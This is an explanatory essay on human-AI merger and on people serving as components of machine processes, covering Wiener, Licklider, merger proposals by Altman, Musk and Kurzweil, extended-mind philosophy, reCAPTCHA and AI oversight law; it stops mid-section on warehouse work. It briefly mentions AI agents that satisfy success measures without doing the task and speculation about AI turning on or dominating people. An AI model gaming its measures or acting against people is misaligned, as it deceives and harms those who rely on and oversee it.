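# Human-AI Merger and the Use of People as Components of Machine Cognition

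## What it means for a person to be a component of a machine

In a human-AI merger, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system are joined so closely, through an implant or constant use, that they act as one system. In a related arrangement, a machine runs a process that uses a person for one of its steps, because the person can do something that the machine cannot do, or can do only with great difficulty or expense. A person in that position is a human component. The person might supply judgement, manual work, the legal standing to sign a contract, or even living nerve cells. Writers disagree on whether AI will make such arrangements common, whether they would be good for anyone, and how long they would last.

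The word "component" needs care because almost everybody who works with a computer does something the computer does not. Three questions help sort the cases: what capacity the person supplies, who decides which step comes next, and whether the person can leave. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others, and much of the confusion in this area comes from assuming that it does.

### From asking a question to supplying the tissue

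The loosest form is consultation. A tenant asks a chatbot what a clause in her lease means and decides what to do with the answer. She is not a component, because the software performs a step in her process and she can stop using it whenever she likes.

Checking a machine's output ties a person to it a little more tightly. A translator who corrects a machine's draft contributes her ability to spot errors, and she mostly works through the sentences in the draft's order. Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when an automated process needs a person's input or approval at some step. The phrase is vague about how much the person matters, since it covers both the translator who rewrites half the page and the clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day.

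In AI-directed labour, software decides what the person does next. A courier's phone shows the next address, the route and the time allowed. The software plans the whole round, but a person has to travel it and work out which doorbell is the right one. The courier can quit, though how freely depends on his rent and what other work is available.

Physical closeness between a person and a machine is a poor guide to which one serves the other. *Bodioid* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a philosophical paper on bodies and artefacts, gives pacemakers and cochlear implants as examples of devices that repair or extend what a body can do. Someone with a pacemaker cannot take it off at will, but she is not a component of a machine, because the device serves her heart and no machine process depends on her. The courier, who has no implant, is far more of a machine part than she is.

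A brain-computer interface (BCI), which reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both, is harder to classify. A device that only reads might let a paralysed person move a cursor, and she still chooses where the cursor goes. If the device can also change her brain activity, whatever controls it could influence what she wants to do next, and it would no longer be obvious who decides.

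In the tightest coupling, living neural tissue serves as the hardware. This has no everyday example, and the closest is the cultures of human neurons that a few laboratories keep alive on electrode chips. The operator chooses every input to these cultures, and it is unclear whether they contain anyone who could leave.

Copying a mind into a computer is different from merging a person with an AI, though people often mention the two together. In the online dialogue *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, mishka and Helm-Burger try to distinguish them. Helm-Burger defines a digital human as an emulation of a human brain that acts and changes only by rules drawn from detailed observation of real neurons. An "upload" is an emulation of this kind that reproduces a particular person. Neither definition involves joining a human to an AI. Helm-Burger defines merger much more loosely, to include implants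 with read or write access as well as systems that need no surgery but control much of what people see and hear while taking instructions from them. It also includes an emulated brain with a fast connection to an AI, so the two projects can overlap.

The dialogue's more useful contrast is between how emulations and merged systems grow. An emulation that follows biological rules can run faster than a brain and copy itself, but it cannot freely add neurons. The easiest way to make a merged system more powerful is to enlarge its AI, so a person who starts out in charge of the partnership may not stay in charge, even if nobody intends the change. mishka thinks it reasonable to insist that people be able to disconnect, take a long pause and reconnect later, but still regards the outcome as highly uncertain.

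### Wiener, the cyborg and symbiosis

The worry that people might become machine parts applies even without implants or computers. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined the term cybernetics for the science of control and communication in animals and machines, raised it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He called the first edition a "protest against this inhuman use of human beings", and he objected to any organisation in which all orders come from above and none return. In the revised edition of 1954, he wrote that when an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that the raw material is flesh and blood. He counted armies, corporations, government bureaus and large laboratories as machines of this kind.

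Wiener feared that some people would use machines to tighten their control over the rest, but he did not think the machines themselves were the danger. He knew Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines otherwise unable to act conquer mankind by using men as their subordinate organs, and he warned against taking Butler's foresight too seriously. His reassurance rested partly on the limits of the machine of his day, which he described as far too crude for independent purposes. He said that its weakness "saves us so far".

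The same chapter of Wiener's book discusses Maelzel's chess-playing machine, which Edgar Allan Poe exposed as a fraud. A man hidden inside served as the component that chose the moves, because no mechanism could do so. Wiener then explains how a computing machine could play passably by examining every possibility two moves ahead and choosing the most favourable position, so that it would no longer need the hidden man.

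Ten years later, Clynes and Kline introduced the term "cyborg" with the opposite hope. In *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), they proposed adapting astronauts to space instead of enclosing them in a fragile bubble of Earth's environment. Their cyborg was an organism with added parts that regulate the body without conscious attention; the word now covers any organism whose functioning depends on built-in or closely coupled technology. One design would sense an astronaut's blood pressure, compare it with a reference value and use the difference to control the release of a drug from a capsule under the skin. Such capsules already existed, and the article included a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one implanted. Clynes and Kline argued that an astronaut who must keep adjusting equipment merely to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine", and that automating this work would leave him free to explore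 and think.

So in Clynes and Kline's scheme the machine is a component of the person, with one exception. They expected that an astronaut might have a psychotic episode on a long voyage and refuse medication, so they proposed letting a crewmate or someone on Earth trigger the injection remotely. That may well be the right medical choice, but it also means that someone else could control a device meant to free its wearer.

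In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) modelled the close coupling of people and computers on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can do without the other. He had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He expected computers to take over that clerical work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and step in when something very improbable happened.

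Licklider distinguished this from systems that were meant to be fully automatic but fell short. The operators in such a system mainly do what nobody has managed to automate, and they are there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines", a name that fits the courier's case rather well.

Licklider expected the symbiosis of people and machines to be temporary. He conceded "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone and called the partnership a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He wrote that people would set the goals, but qualified this with "at least in the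 early years".

### Batteries and specialists

Two works of fiction from 1999 popularized the idea of people as components of a machine, and they differ in what the people are useful for.

In the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix*, a machine intelligence keeps humanity in a shared simulation and, in the words of the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Matrix, The*, "farms humans as living batteries". The machines decide everything and almost nobody gets out. The trouble lies with the capacity. Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, puts the resting consumption of a 185-pound person at roughly 1,350 calories a day, which works out at about 65 watts, and a body cannot give back more energy than its food contained. Whoever has the food could burn it and skip the person. Morpheus, who explains the scheme in the film, credits the human body with "over 25,000 BTUs of body heat" but does not say over what period.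 At Ward's rate it would take nearly five days, and somebody would have to supply the meals. (Morpheus also mentions "a form of fusion", which rather gives the game away.)

Ward mentions that some viewers prefer a revised premise in which the machines want human brains for computing power. Neil Gaiman's tie-in story "Goliath" uses a version of this idea. *Matrix Comics*, on the fan site Matrix Resolutions, reads the story as making each person in a pod a unit of processing and memory. According to the blog post *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*, Gaiman wrote it for the film's official website after reading the script, so the idea is not just an afterthought by fans. The revised premise avoids the thermodynamic objection because a brain, though it cannot be a net source of energy, might conceivably supply computation using fewer resources than the alternatives, but whether it does would depend on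 the resources each requires.

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, a society called the Emergents uses a controlled brain infection to fix a person's mind on a single speciality, a condition known as Focus. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026), an essay that rereads the novel in light of current AI, explains that a student usually goes through higher education and becomes an expert before undergoing Focus, so that others can fully exploit the expertise. The Focused do analysis, translation and programming as parts of larger automated systems, and one character calls them "analytical engines". Their managers choose the work, and some of the Focused can never leave because the process cannot always be reversed.

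The novel is more instructive than the film because Focus works. Nobody can dismiss it as inefficient, so the objection to it has to rest on what it does to people. *A Finite Future* (2011), a review of the book, calls Focus "creepy mind-slavery", and the hero, who dreams of an interstellar empire, gives up the dream because achieving it would do too much harm. The Emergents who run the system are human, much as Wiener would have predicted. Vinge set the story in a region of the galaxy where the laws of physics rule out superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The Focused are valuable partly because their masters cannot build anything to replace them.

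### AI in late 2026, and four views of what comes next

No such law of physics keeps machines from doing the translator's work today. Large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, now do much of the work that Vinge gave to the Focused, including data analysis, translation and programming. Developers also use them to build AI agents, which take a goal and then choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching, running code or sending messages, rather than returning a single answer as a plain chatbot does. These systems still state falsehoods with confidence and sometimes satisfy the measure of success without doing the task. People can rely on them heavily anyway. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* reports that its author uses AI to think and to work, and is becoming less able to manage without it.

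Some people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of Neuralink, have proposed that humans merge with AI to keep pace with it. Others expect people to supply abilities that machines lack, as workers already do for some online services that pay them by the task to make judgements software makes badly. Still others predict that human components will be replaced as soon as something cheaper or faster can do the same job. Some critics hold that using people as components is wrong, however well it works.

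## The case for merging with AI

Most people who argue for merging with AI start from what they expect to happen to anyone who does not. Put together from its best-known versions, their argument has five steps:

1. AI will surpass unaided people in nearly every kind of thinking.
2. Two separate powers that want the same things will come into conflict, or the weaker one will fall behind.
3. A person and an AI joined closely enough would be a single team.
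4. People are already half joined to machines through their phones.
5. So people should widen the link.

The argument also requires a wide enough link to exist before AI gets too far ahead for it to help, a premise supporters often leave out. The point about phones makes the conclusion sound less strange, but it doesn't show that merging would be good for anyone. Supporters also don't all accept the same steps. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google researcher who has predicted a merger for decades, rejects the idea that humans and AI are two competing powers.

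### Altman, Musk and the fear of a rival

Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, takes it as settled that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first. He then asks what happens when two species both want to be the dominant one. They will have conflict, he says, and so he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise he expects humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.)

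Altman does not explain why an AI would want dominance, or why connecting such an AI to people would make it care about them. He hopes a merge will produce a team whose members care about each other, but connecting them doesn't by itself make them care.

As evidence that the merge has already begun, Altman writes that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He says he was becoming extremely addicted to the internet himself until he made a real effort to resist. These examples show that a machine can work its way into someone's life without surgery, but they are odd support for a wider link, because in all of them the influence runs from the machine to the person. In his 2025 post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman even uses social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, because their algorithms exploit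 people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones.

The 2025 post also changes the order of events. Altman still thinks the merge is slowly happening, and he expects some people to "plug in" while many others live much as before. But his plan begins with solving the alignment problem, which he describes as guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. He would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He suggests that AI-accelerated science might deliver high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces by about 2035. If superintelligence has to be made safe before people can merge with it, they can't rely on the merger to make it safe.

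Musk's version depends on bandwidth, the amount of information that a link can carry in a given time. He explained it to the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, also from 2017. Urban writes that people experience two layers of the brain as themselves: the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger, and the cortex, which reasons. Musk wants to add a "digital tertiary layer", an interface across the whole brain that connects it to a personal AI in the cloud. He thinks that with a fast enough connection, the AI's answer to a problem would feel like the person's own idea, and disagreeing with it would feel like indecision.

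With a slow connection, such as two thumbs on a phone, Musk expects the AI to go its own way, because talking to people would take too long. It would then remain "other", and he thinks the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on people. Those who don't merge might end up as something like house cats. ("A house cat's a good outcome, by the way," he added.)

Urban was not fully convinced. He says the idea that the AI would *be* him made sense one night but no longer did the next day. His own list of dangers raises a further difficulty, because it includes a hacker who changes somebody's vote without the victim knowing. A thought can evidently feel like one's own but come from somebody else, so the feeling of unity that Musk describes would not show that the AI and the person want the same things.

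Musk also has a political argument. He imagines billions of human-AI "symbiotes" making decisions together, so that no one person or machine could overpower the rest. He says one Superman is not a problem if everyone comes from Superman's home planet. This is a decent argument for spreading AI widely, but that doesn't require brain implants. According to Urban, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI for much the same purpose.

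Urban asked whether even a whole-brain interface would be enough, given how much faster computers think. Musk conceded that the interface would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

### Kurzweil, Ball and Buterin

Kurzweil agrees that AI will far exceed unaided people but denies that it will be anybody's rival. He calls computers "an extension of us" in a statement about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reproduced in EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book* (2024). According to Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the book predicts that around 2045, with help from superhuman AI, engineers will build interfaces that add "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Kurzweil, as Nautilus explains, uses "singularity" to mean something closer to a fusion of people and technology, while many futurists use it for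 the moment when AI can improve and copy itself.

Kurzweil wants people to merge with AI because the skull limits the size of the brain, while the cloud has no such limit. In a TED talk reported by NAB Amplify, he said that nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the body, would connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s and that this would expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He compared the connection to the one a phone provides. If the comparison holds, merging simply makes people cleverer, and there is no second species to make peace with. But the comparison assumes that a superhuman AI, like a phone, will have no aims of its own that matter.

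In the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Humanity's Next Leap*, AI policy writer Dean Ball worries about how people will keep their grasp on a rapidly changing world, even if no AI tries to harm them. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a thousand-person one. He doubts that governments could hold AI back by acceptable means, since they would have to police the copying of software by force anywhere in the world. He therefore thinks people will have to augment their brains to keep up, though he admits nobody knows whether this will work.

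Ball has modest devices in mind, such as earbuds that already filter and remix the sound around their wearer, and headbands that detect fatigue in heavy machinery operators by reading electrical activity through the scalp. AI is good at extracting meaning from crude signals like these. Ball also allows that a better user interface might be enough, much as writing changed human thought without any hardware in the head.

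Ball wants each person to decide whether and how to merge, but he acknowledges that in a market, people who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He expects that governments will eventually have to protect anyone who opts out. A worker who must merge or lose her job has little real choice, and this problem becomes more serious the better merging works.

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, made a defensive version of this case in "My techno-optimism", an essay from late November 2023. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted more caution about AI. He favours what he calls d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up the technologies that help people protect themselves. According to the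 crypto news site ForkLog, his condition is that people should not have to rely on a central authority to decide who is good and who is bad.

Brain-computer interfaces are part of this programme because they could reduce delay. If an AI system needs a person's approval at every step and she takes several seconds to read each request, she is the slowest part of the system, and anyone who wants faster results has a reason to remove her. Buterin argued that an interface could cut the two-way exchange from seconds to milliseconds and so help people keep "meaningful agency" over the world, according to FXStreet (2023). This would weaken the incentive to remove her where reading and typing cause the delay, but would do much less where she needs ten minutes to decide whether a plan is good.

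### Otto's notebook

The claim that people have already half merged with their devices has a respectable philosophical basis. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the skull. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes whatever he needs to know and which he carries everywhere, and sets off too.

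Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what the memory does for her. They argue that if a process would count as part of thinking inside the head, it should not stop counting merely because it happens outside. They limit this claim to resources like Otto's notebook, which he always has with him, can search easily, and trusts without checking. He also accepted each fact when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

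Many people's phone address books pass all these tests. If Clark and Chalmers are right, those people are already joined to a device in the sense that matters, and an implant would only shorten the connection. This is a useful reply to the objection that merging crosses a natural boundary at the skull.

A chatbot fits the extended mind argument less well than Otto's notebook does. It is always at hand and easy to consult, but unlike the notebook, which holds what Otto wrote in it, a chatbot composes new answers, including ones its user has never considered or accepted. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for this kind of collaboration, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into external tools.

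Trust is the more awkward condition, because it puts a careless user closer to merging with an AI than a careful one. Otto's notebook is part of his mind partly because he does not check it. A careful user does check what a chatbot tells her, so by this test the AI stays outside her mind.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept a close union between people and AI and try to make it safe. They argue that designers should treat the person and the AI as one system in which each checks the other, instead of treating alignment as constraining an external machine. People would keep the goals and value judgements, while the AI would supply pattern recognition and calculation. Without such a structure, they warn, people who delegate to AI would gradually lose the ability to evaluate what it gives them. They also argue that AI shapes attention before conscious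 thought begins, where ordinary oversight cannot reach. This makes their proposal harder to carry out, since people cannot easily check an influence they have not noticed.

Clark holds that the biological organism remains at the centre of an extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the field, challenges this with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition", in which the machine is at the centre and people are among the outside resources it uses. If a machine consulted a person as reliably as Otto consults his notebook, Clark and Chalmers's reasoning would seem to make the person part of the machine's thinking. The philosophy supports the claim that people and machines can form one system, but it doesn't show that the person would be the one doing the thinking.

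### Merge Labs and Subsense

Altman is now trying to build the link. Merge Labs, which he co-founded, announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from investors that include OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Metaverse Post's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that OpenAI is the largest investor and will help the company develop AI models for scientific research. Altman is involved in a personal capacity. OpenAI says it invested because computers become more useful when people can express their intentions to them more directly, a reason unrelated to rival species.

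Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons than present implants do, with less surgery. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes the company's first approach, which uses ultrasound. Ultrasound can pass several centimetres into the brain, whereas electrodes pick up only nearby neurons. To get a clearer signal, the company would add proteins to the neurons, presumably by gene therapy, to indicate the cells' activity. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head.

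Most of this does not exist yet in a form doctors could use. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and an adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Merge Labs plans to start with medical trials and says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

Altman's own interest in merging has limits. At a press dinner in August 2025, he said he "would definitely not sew something to my brain" (Abdullahi, 2025, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*). He would like to think a question and have ChatGPT respond, and said he perhaps wanted the device to be "read-only". Such a device might work like a very good keyboard, but the answer would still have to reach him through his eyes or ears, whereas Musk's tertiary layer and Kurzweil's virtual neurons both require write access to the brain. Altman's co-founders at Merge Labs go further than he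 does. They discuss input as well as output, and say that ultrasound could also change brain activity.

In September 2026 Kurzweil also became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. He said the eventual aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up.

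These schedules are a problem for the argument from rivalry. Musk told Urban that people should not develop digital superintelligence too far ahead of a merged interface. In 2017 he guessed that people without disabilities could use one in eight to ten years, or 2025 to 2027, though he warned that this depended on regulators. Oreskovic reports that Neuralink has implanted its chips in roughly a dozen people, and the users he describes are paralysed patients. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was close to building superintelligence. If he is right, and Merge Labs is right that the link will take decades, it will arrive long after the superintelligence it is meant to protect people from. Even if AI speeds up the research, as supporters could argue, the AI would still come first. The schedules are less of a problem for Ball's version, because earbuds and improved software do not have to wait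 for gene therapy.

### Who is on the team, and how many

Two critics writing in 2026 attack the promise of a single team. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Torres (2026) asks who would be allowed to join it and who would own the computers it ran on. Torres answers that the billionaires who control the technology will never share it with everyone else, and cites as evidence their gated communities, apocalypse bunkers and wish to leave for Mars.

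Supporters can point out that Merge Labs says it wants a device that as many people as possible can use, and that Altman's 2025 plan calls for wide access to superintelligence. Expensive technologies have often become cheap, as phones did. But this reply doesn't address ownership, because someone whose third layer of thought runs on a company's servers depends on that company however little she pays. Wide access could also add to the pressure that worries Ball. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes Silicon Valley as expecting people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

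Torres also denies that merging would count as survival. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories at will, so Torres regards them as a new species, "digital posthumans". Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* likewise argues that Altman's good outcome would still mean the end of humanity. This objection is stronger against uploading than against merger, though Altman has blurred the two. He told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that uploading was the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and that he would love it. A supporter who wants only an ultrasound device can reply that its wearer still has a body and still grows old.

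*The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests that very advanced technology might lead people to combine with one another, so that a merger would leave fewer persons than before. It questions Altman's idea of one team, which seems to include all humans and all machines in ever-growing numbers. Its main examples come from fiction. In Greg Egan's story "Closer", two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and finally become one digital being. In a novel by J. G. Ballard, the hero sets about absorbing a whole town.

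Novels are weak evidence about what people will do, and supporters of merging dispute the worry that it would create a hive mind. When Urban asked the experts he interviewed about this, almost all of them expected the opposite, because technology has so far made it easier for people to be individuals. Musk told him that nobody would be able to read a person's thoughts unless that person chose to send them.

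Musk's case for merging depends on a fast enough link dissolving the boundary between a person and an AI, so that the AI is no longer "other". If speed can do that, it is hard to see why it would not also dissolve the boundary between two people who share an equally fast link. Supporters can reply that people would stay separate by keeping some control over the link, but then a person and an AI could stay separate in the same way, and Musk would still have the rival he set out to avoid.

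## The case that machines will use people for what they lack

People can end up inside machine processes without anyone wanting a merger. A company that automates a job often finds that software can do nearly all of it, but that one step is either too hard for the software or cheaper to do by hand. Paying a person to do that step is often cheaper than waiting for better software.

Better machines can temporarily increase the demand for the work people still do. Suppose a report costs $100 to produce by hand, including $5 for an expert's final check. If software does the rest for $5 instead of $95, the report costs $10, and customers may order many more. Twenty times as many orders would require twenty times as much checking. The increase lasts only until software can do the check equally well for less money.

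People can supply at least five things that machines lack or find costly:

- Perception and judgement on odd cases, such as a smudged word or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a street.
- Training signals, meaning the labels, corrections and ratings from which software learns.
- Hands and physical presence, for example to carry a parcel upstairs or see whether a shop exists.
- Legal standing, since a program cannot sign a contract in its own right or answer for it in court.
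- Trust from other people, who may believe a recommendation or open a door because a human being is on the other side.

### Brains as processors

The computer scientist Luis von Ahn popularized the name for the first of these arrangements. His doctoral thesis, *Human computation* (2005), proposed using human processing power on problems that computers could not yet solve. In a later talk, also called *Human Computation* (2010), he said that he treated human brains as processors in a distributed system, each doing a small part of one large computation.

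Unlike an ordinary processor, which runs whatever program it receives, a person needs a reason to take part. One of von Ahn's solutions was to make the work a game. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Player* describes a version in which players try to guess each other's thoughts about a picture, and their guesses become its labels.

His best-known system, reCAPTCHA, used work people were already doing. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, usually a row of distorted letters, that a website sets to keep automated programs out. *reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 paper by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, estimated that people typed more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day. The system replaced the random letters with words that computers had failed to read in old books and newspapers.

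The system first ran two optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn images of print into text, on each scanned page. If the programs disagreed about a word or the word was not in an English dictionary, the system showed a distorted image of it to a website visitor, next to a second word it had already identified. If the visitor typed the known word correctly, the system accepted her as human and recorded her reading of the other word as a plausible guess.

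Each human guess counted as one vote and each OCR program's guess as half a vote. A spelling needed 2.5 votes to win, so two people who agreed with each other and with one of the programs were enough. If they agreed with neither program, the system showed the word to a third person. When the first three people all gave the same answer and neither program matched it, the system added the word to its known words and used it to test other visitors.

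reCAPTCHA correctly transcribed 99.1 per cent of 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, while a standard OCR program got 83.5 per cent right. Two professionals who transcribed the same articles originally made 189 errors, compared with reCAPTCHA's 216. In reCAPTCHA's first year, website visitors deciphered more than 440 million words.

reCAPTCHA used human time inefficiently, though. Visitors solved about 1.2 billion puzzles to decipher those words, or 2.7 puzzles per word. A book of 100,000 words contains about 25,000 that the programs flag as suspicious, so it would take roughly 68,000 puzzles. At the 13 seconds per puzzle that von Ahn and colleagues measured, that is nearly 250 hours. Two typists who each copied the whole book at 60 words a minute would need about 56 hours in total. reCAPTCHA was cheap because its operators paid for none of the visitors' hours, and the visitors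 would have had to solve some puzzle anyway. A human component can therefore be the cheapest option for a system's operator even when it takes more human time than the alternative.

The human answers could also help computers learn to do the work without people. According to Smithsonian Magazine, researchers were more excited about training computers to do dull chores than about getting people to do them.

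### A computer that can call a person

Programmers divide programs into subroutines, short pieces of code that each do one job and return an answer. In 2007 Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir asked what happens if one of the subroutines is a person. They began with the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and allowed it to send questions to a person and use the replies. They called the result a human-assisted Turing machine.

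The person acts as an oracle, the theorists' term for a box that answers a certain kind of question by unspecified means. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* sets out four versions. In the simplest, the person has a collection of "languages", each a set of strings of symbols, and for each one she can tell in constant time whether a given string belongs. One language might contain every scanned image of the handwritten word "paid". The second version makes her answering time a function of the question's length, with a separate function for each language. The third gives her a probability of being right. The last adds a function for reward, because people do better on some tasks when they are paid.

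Shahaf and Amir then expressed the work needed to solve a problem as a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the human's share and Φ_M is the machine's. A single total would obscure the human's share, which matters most, because a computer can run billions of steps while a person reads one question.

Suppose a program has to transcribe 10,000 cleanly printed pages in an unfamiliar typeface. It sorts the letter shapes into groups of identical ones, shows a person one shape from each group, and applies her answer to the rest of the group. Ignoring punctuation and numerals, she answers 52 questions, one for each capital and small letter. She would answer the same 52 if there were a million pages. In computer science notation, her share of the work is O(1), meaning it stays below a fixed limit however long the document gets, while the machine's share grows with the document.

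Suppose the pages are so faded that no two copies of a letter look alike. The sorting trick fails, and a person has to read each word the program cannot. At 250 words a page and one unreadable word in five, about the failure rate that von Ahn and colleagues found for older print, she has to read 500,000 words. Her share of the work is now O(n), meaning it grows in proportion to the length of the document. The same job that needed one person for an afternoon when the sorting trick worked now needs a workforce.

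Treating people as interchangeable parts can use far more of their time, because each new worker lacks the previous one's memory of the task. If a machine passes a conversation of n sentences to one person who remembers it all, she reads n sentences. If a different worker takes over at each sentence and has to read everything so far, the workers together read 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 sentences. For a hundred sentences, that is 5,050 instead of 100.

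The model accounts for a person's time and errors, and includes pay as a way to get better answers. It leaves out whether the person is tired, what else they could be doing and whether they mind. *Toward Complexity Measures for Systems Involving Human Computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) later kept the same focus, using a "Human Oracle Model" to compare real systems by how much human processing they need.

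Programmers have written subroutines that rely on people's answers. *Micro Perceptual Human Computation for Visual Tasks* includes a function that takes a photograph and a list of points and returns the direction the surface faces at each point. People supply the directions. Ordinary code then fills in the rest of the surface, and it works the same way whether the directions came from people or from a program.

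A machine can also choose whether to call on a person at all. Shahaf and Horvitz (2010), in *Generalized Task Markets for Human and Machine Computation*, described planning software that splits a job and sends each piece to a person or a program. An earlier report, *Investigation of Human-Computer Task Markets* (2009), explains that the software compares their competence, availability and price. In their prototype, Lingua Mechanica, people with suitable language skills improved a machine's rough translations. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2011), Horvitz had larger ambitions for such a system. If a child failed to come home, it might search the web for recent images of the child's route, or recruit volunteers as "a network of human sensors".

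This is the economic argument written as a program. The planner chooses between people and machines solely on value for money, so it assigns the step to a person only as long as she is the better value.

### The people already inside

Current AI systems depend on people in several ways. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020), a study of online platform workers by Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville, describes three roles. Trainers prepare the examples from which a system learns, for instance by outlining the pedestrians in street photographs. Verifiers check what the system produces, for instance by comparing a voice assistant's transcript with the recording. Imitators do the job themselves while the customer thinks software is doing it.

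In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) includes dependence on people in her definition of AI, which covers any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human cognitive labour. She distinguishes three forms: enhancement, replacement and displacement. An abacus enhances the arithmetic of someone who knows how to use it. A calculator displaces a skill when a child relies on it and never learns to add. Guest argues that technology that displaces skills tends to hide the people whose labour it needs. For example, someone talking to a chatbot can easily forget the low-paid workers who refined it, or who may be refining it at that moment.

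Guest's definition is broad enough to include alarm clocks, which replaced the people who used to wake workers by knocking on their windows. A definition this broad almost automatically makes all AI involve human cognition, but it doesn't show that every system needs a person while it runs. A chatbot can answer questions after the people who trained it have stopped working on it. Her argument is better evidence that people helped make these systems than that the systems will keep using people as components.

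Driverless taxis already use people for judgement that their software lacks. When a car cannot interpret a scene, it can send camera images and a question to a worker in a remote centre. She might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round a parked lorry, while the car typically continues to steer and brake. One worker can serve several cars because most of them need no help most of the time, so the company needs human judgement only for occasional minutes.

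In other cases, the law creates the need for people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Once the Act's rules for these systems apply, developers will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

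Laws that require human overseers support the view that machines will use people, even if the machines aren't bad at anything. Better software may remove the need for somebody to read a smudged word, but a company will go on paying an overseer as long as the law demands one, even if she never finds a mistake.

The quality of the human supervision a company pays for may vary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends treating human judgement as a scarce resource. It proposes experiments that plant an error to see whether the supervisor notices, and that measure how much worse supervision gets when she is tired or has too many agents to watch. Without such tests, a supervisor might sign off on work without judging it.

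### From Manna to the warehouse

AI-directed labour relies more on a worker's hands than on the rest of her abilities. In many large warehouses, a scanner or screen shows each worker the next item and its location, while software records how long she takes. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and assess work. In some warehouses, robots also bring the shelves to her, so her remaining task is to pick out awkwardly shaped objects.

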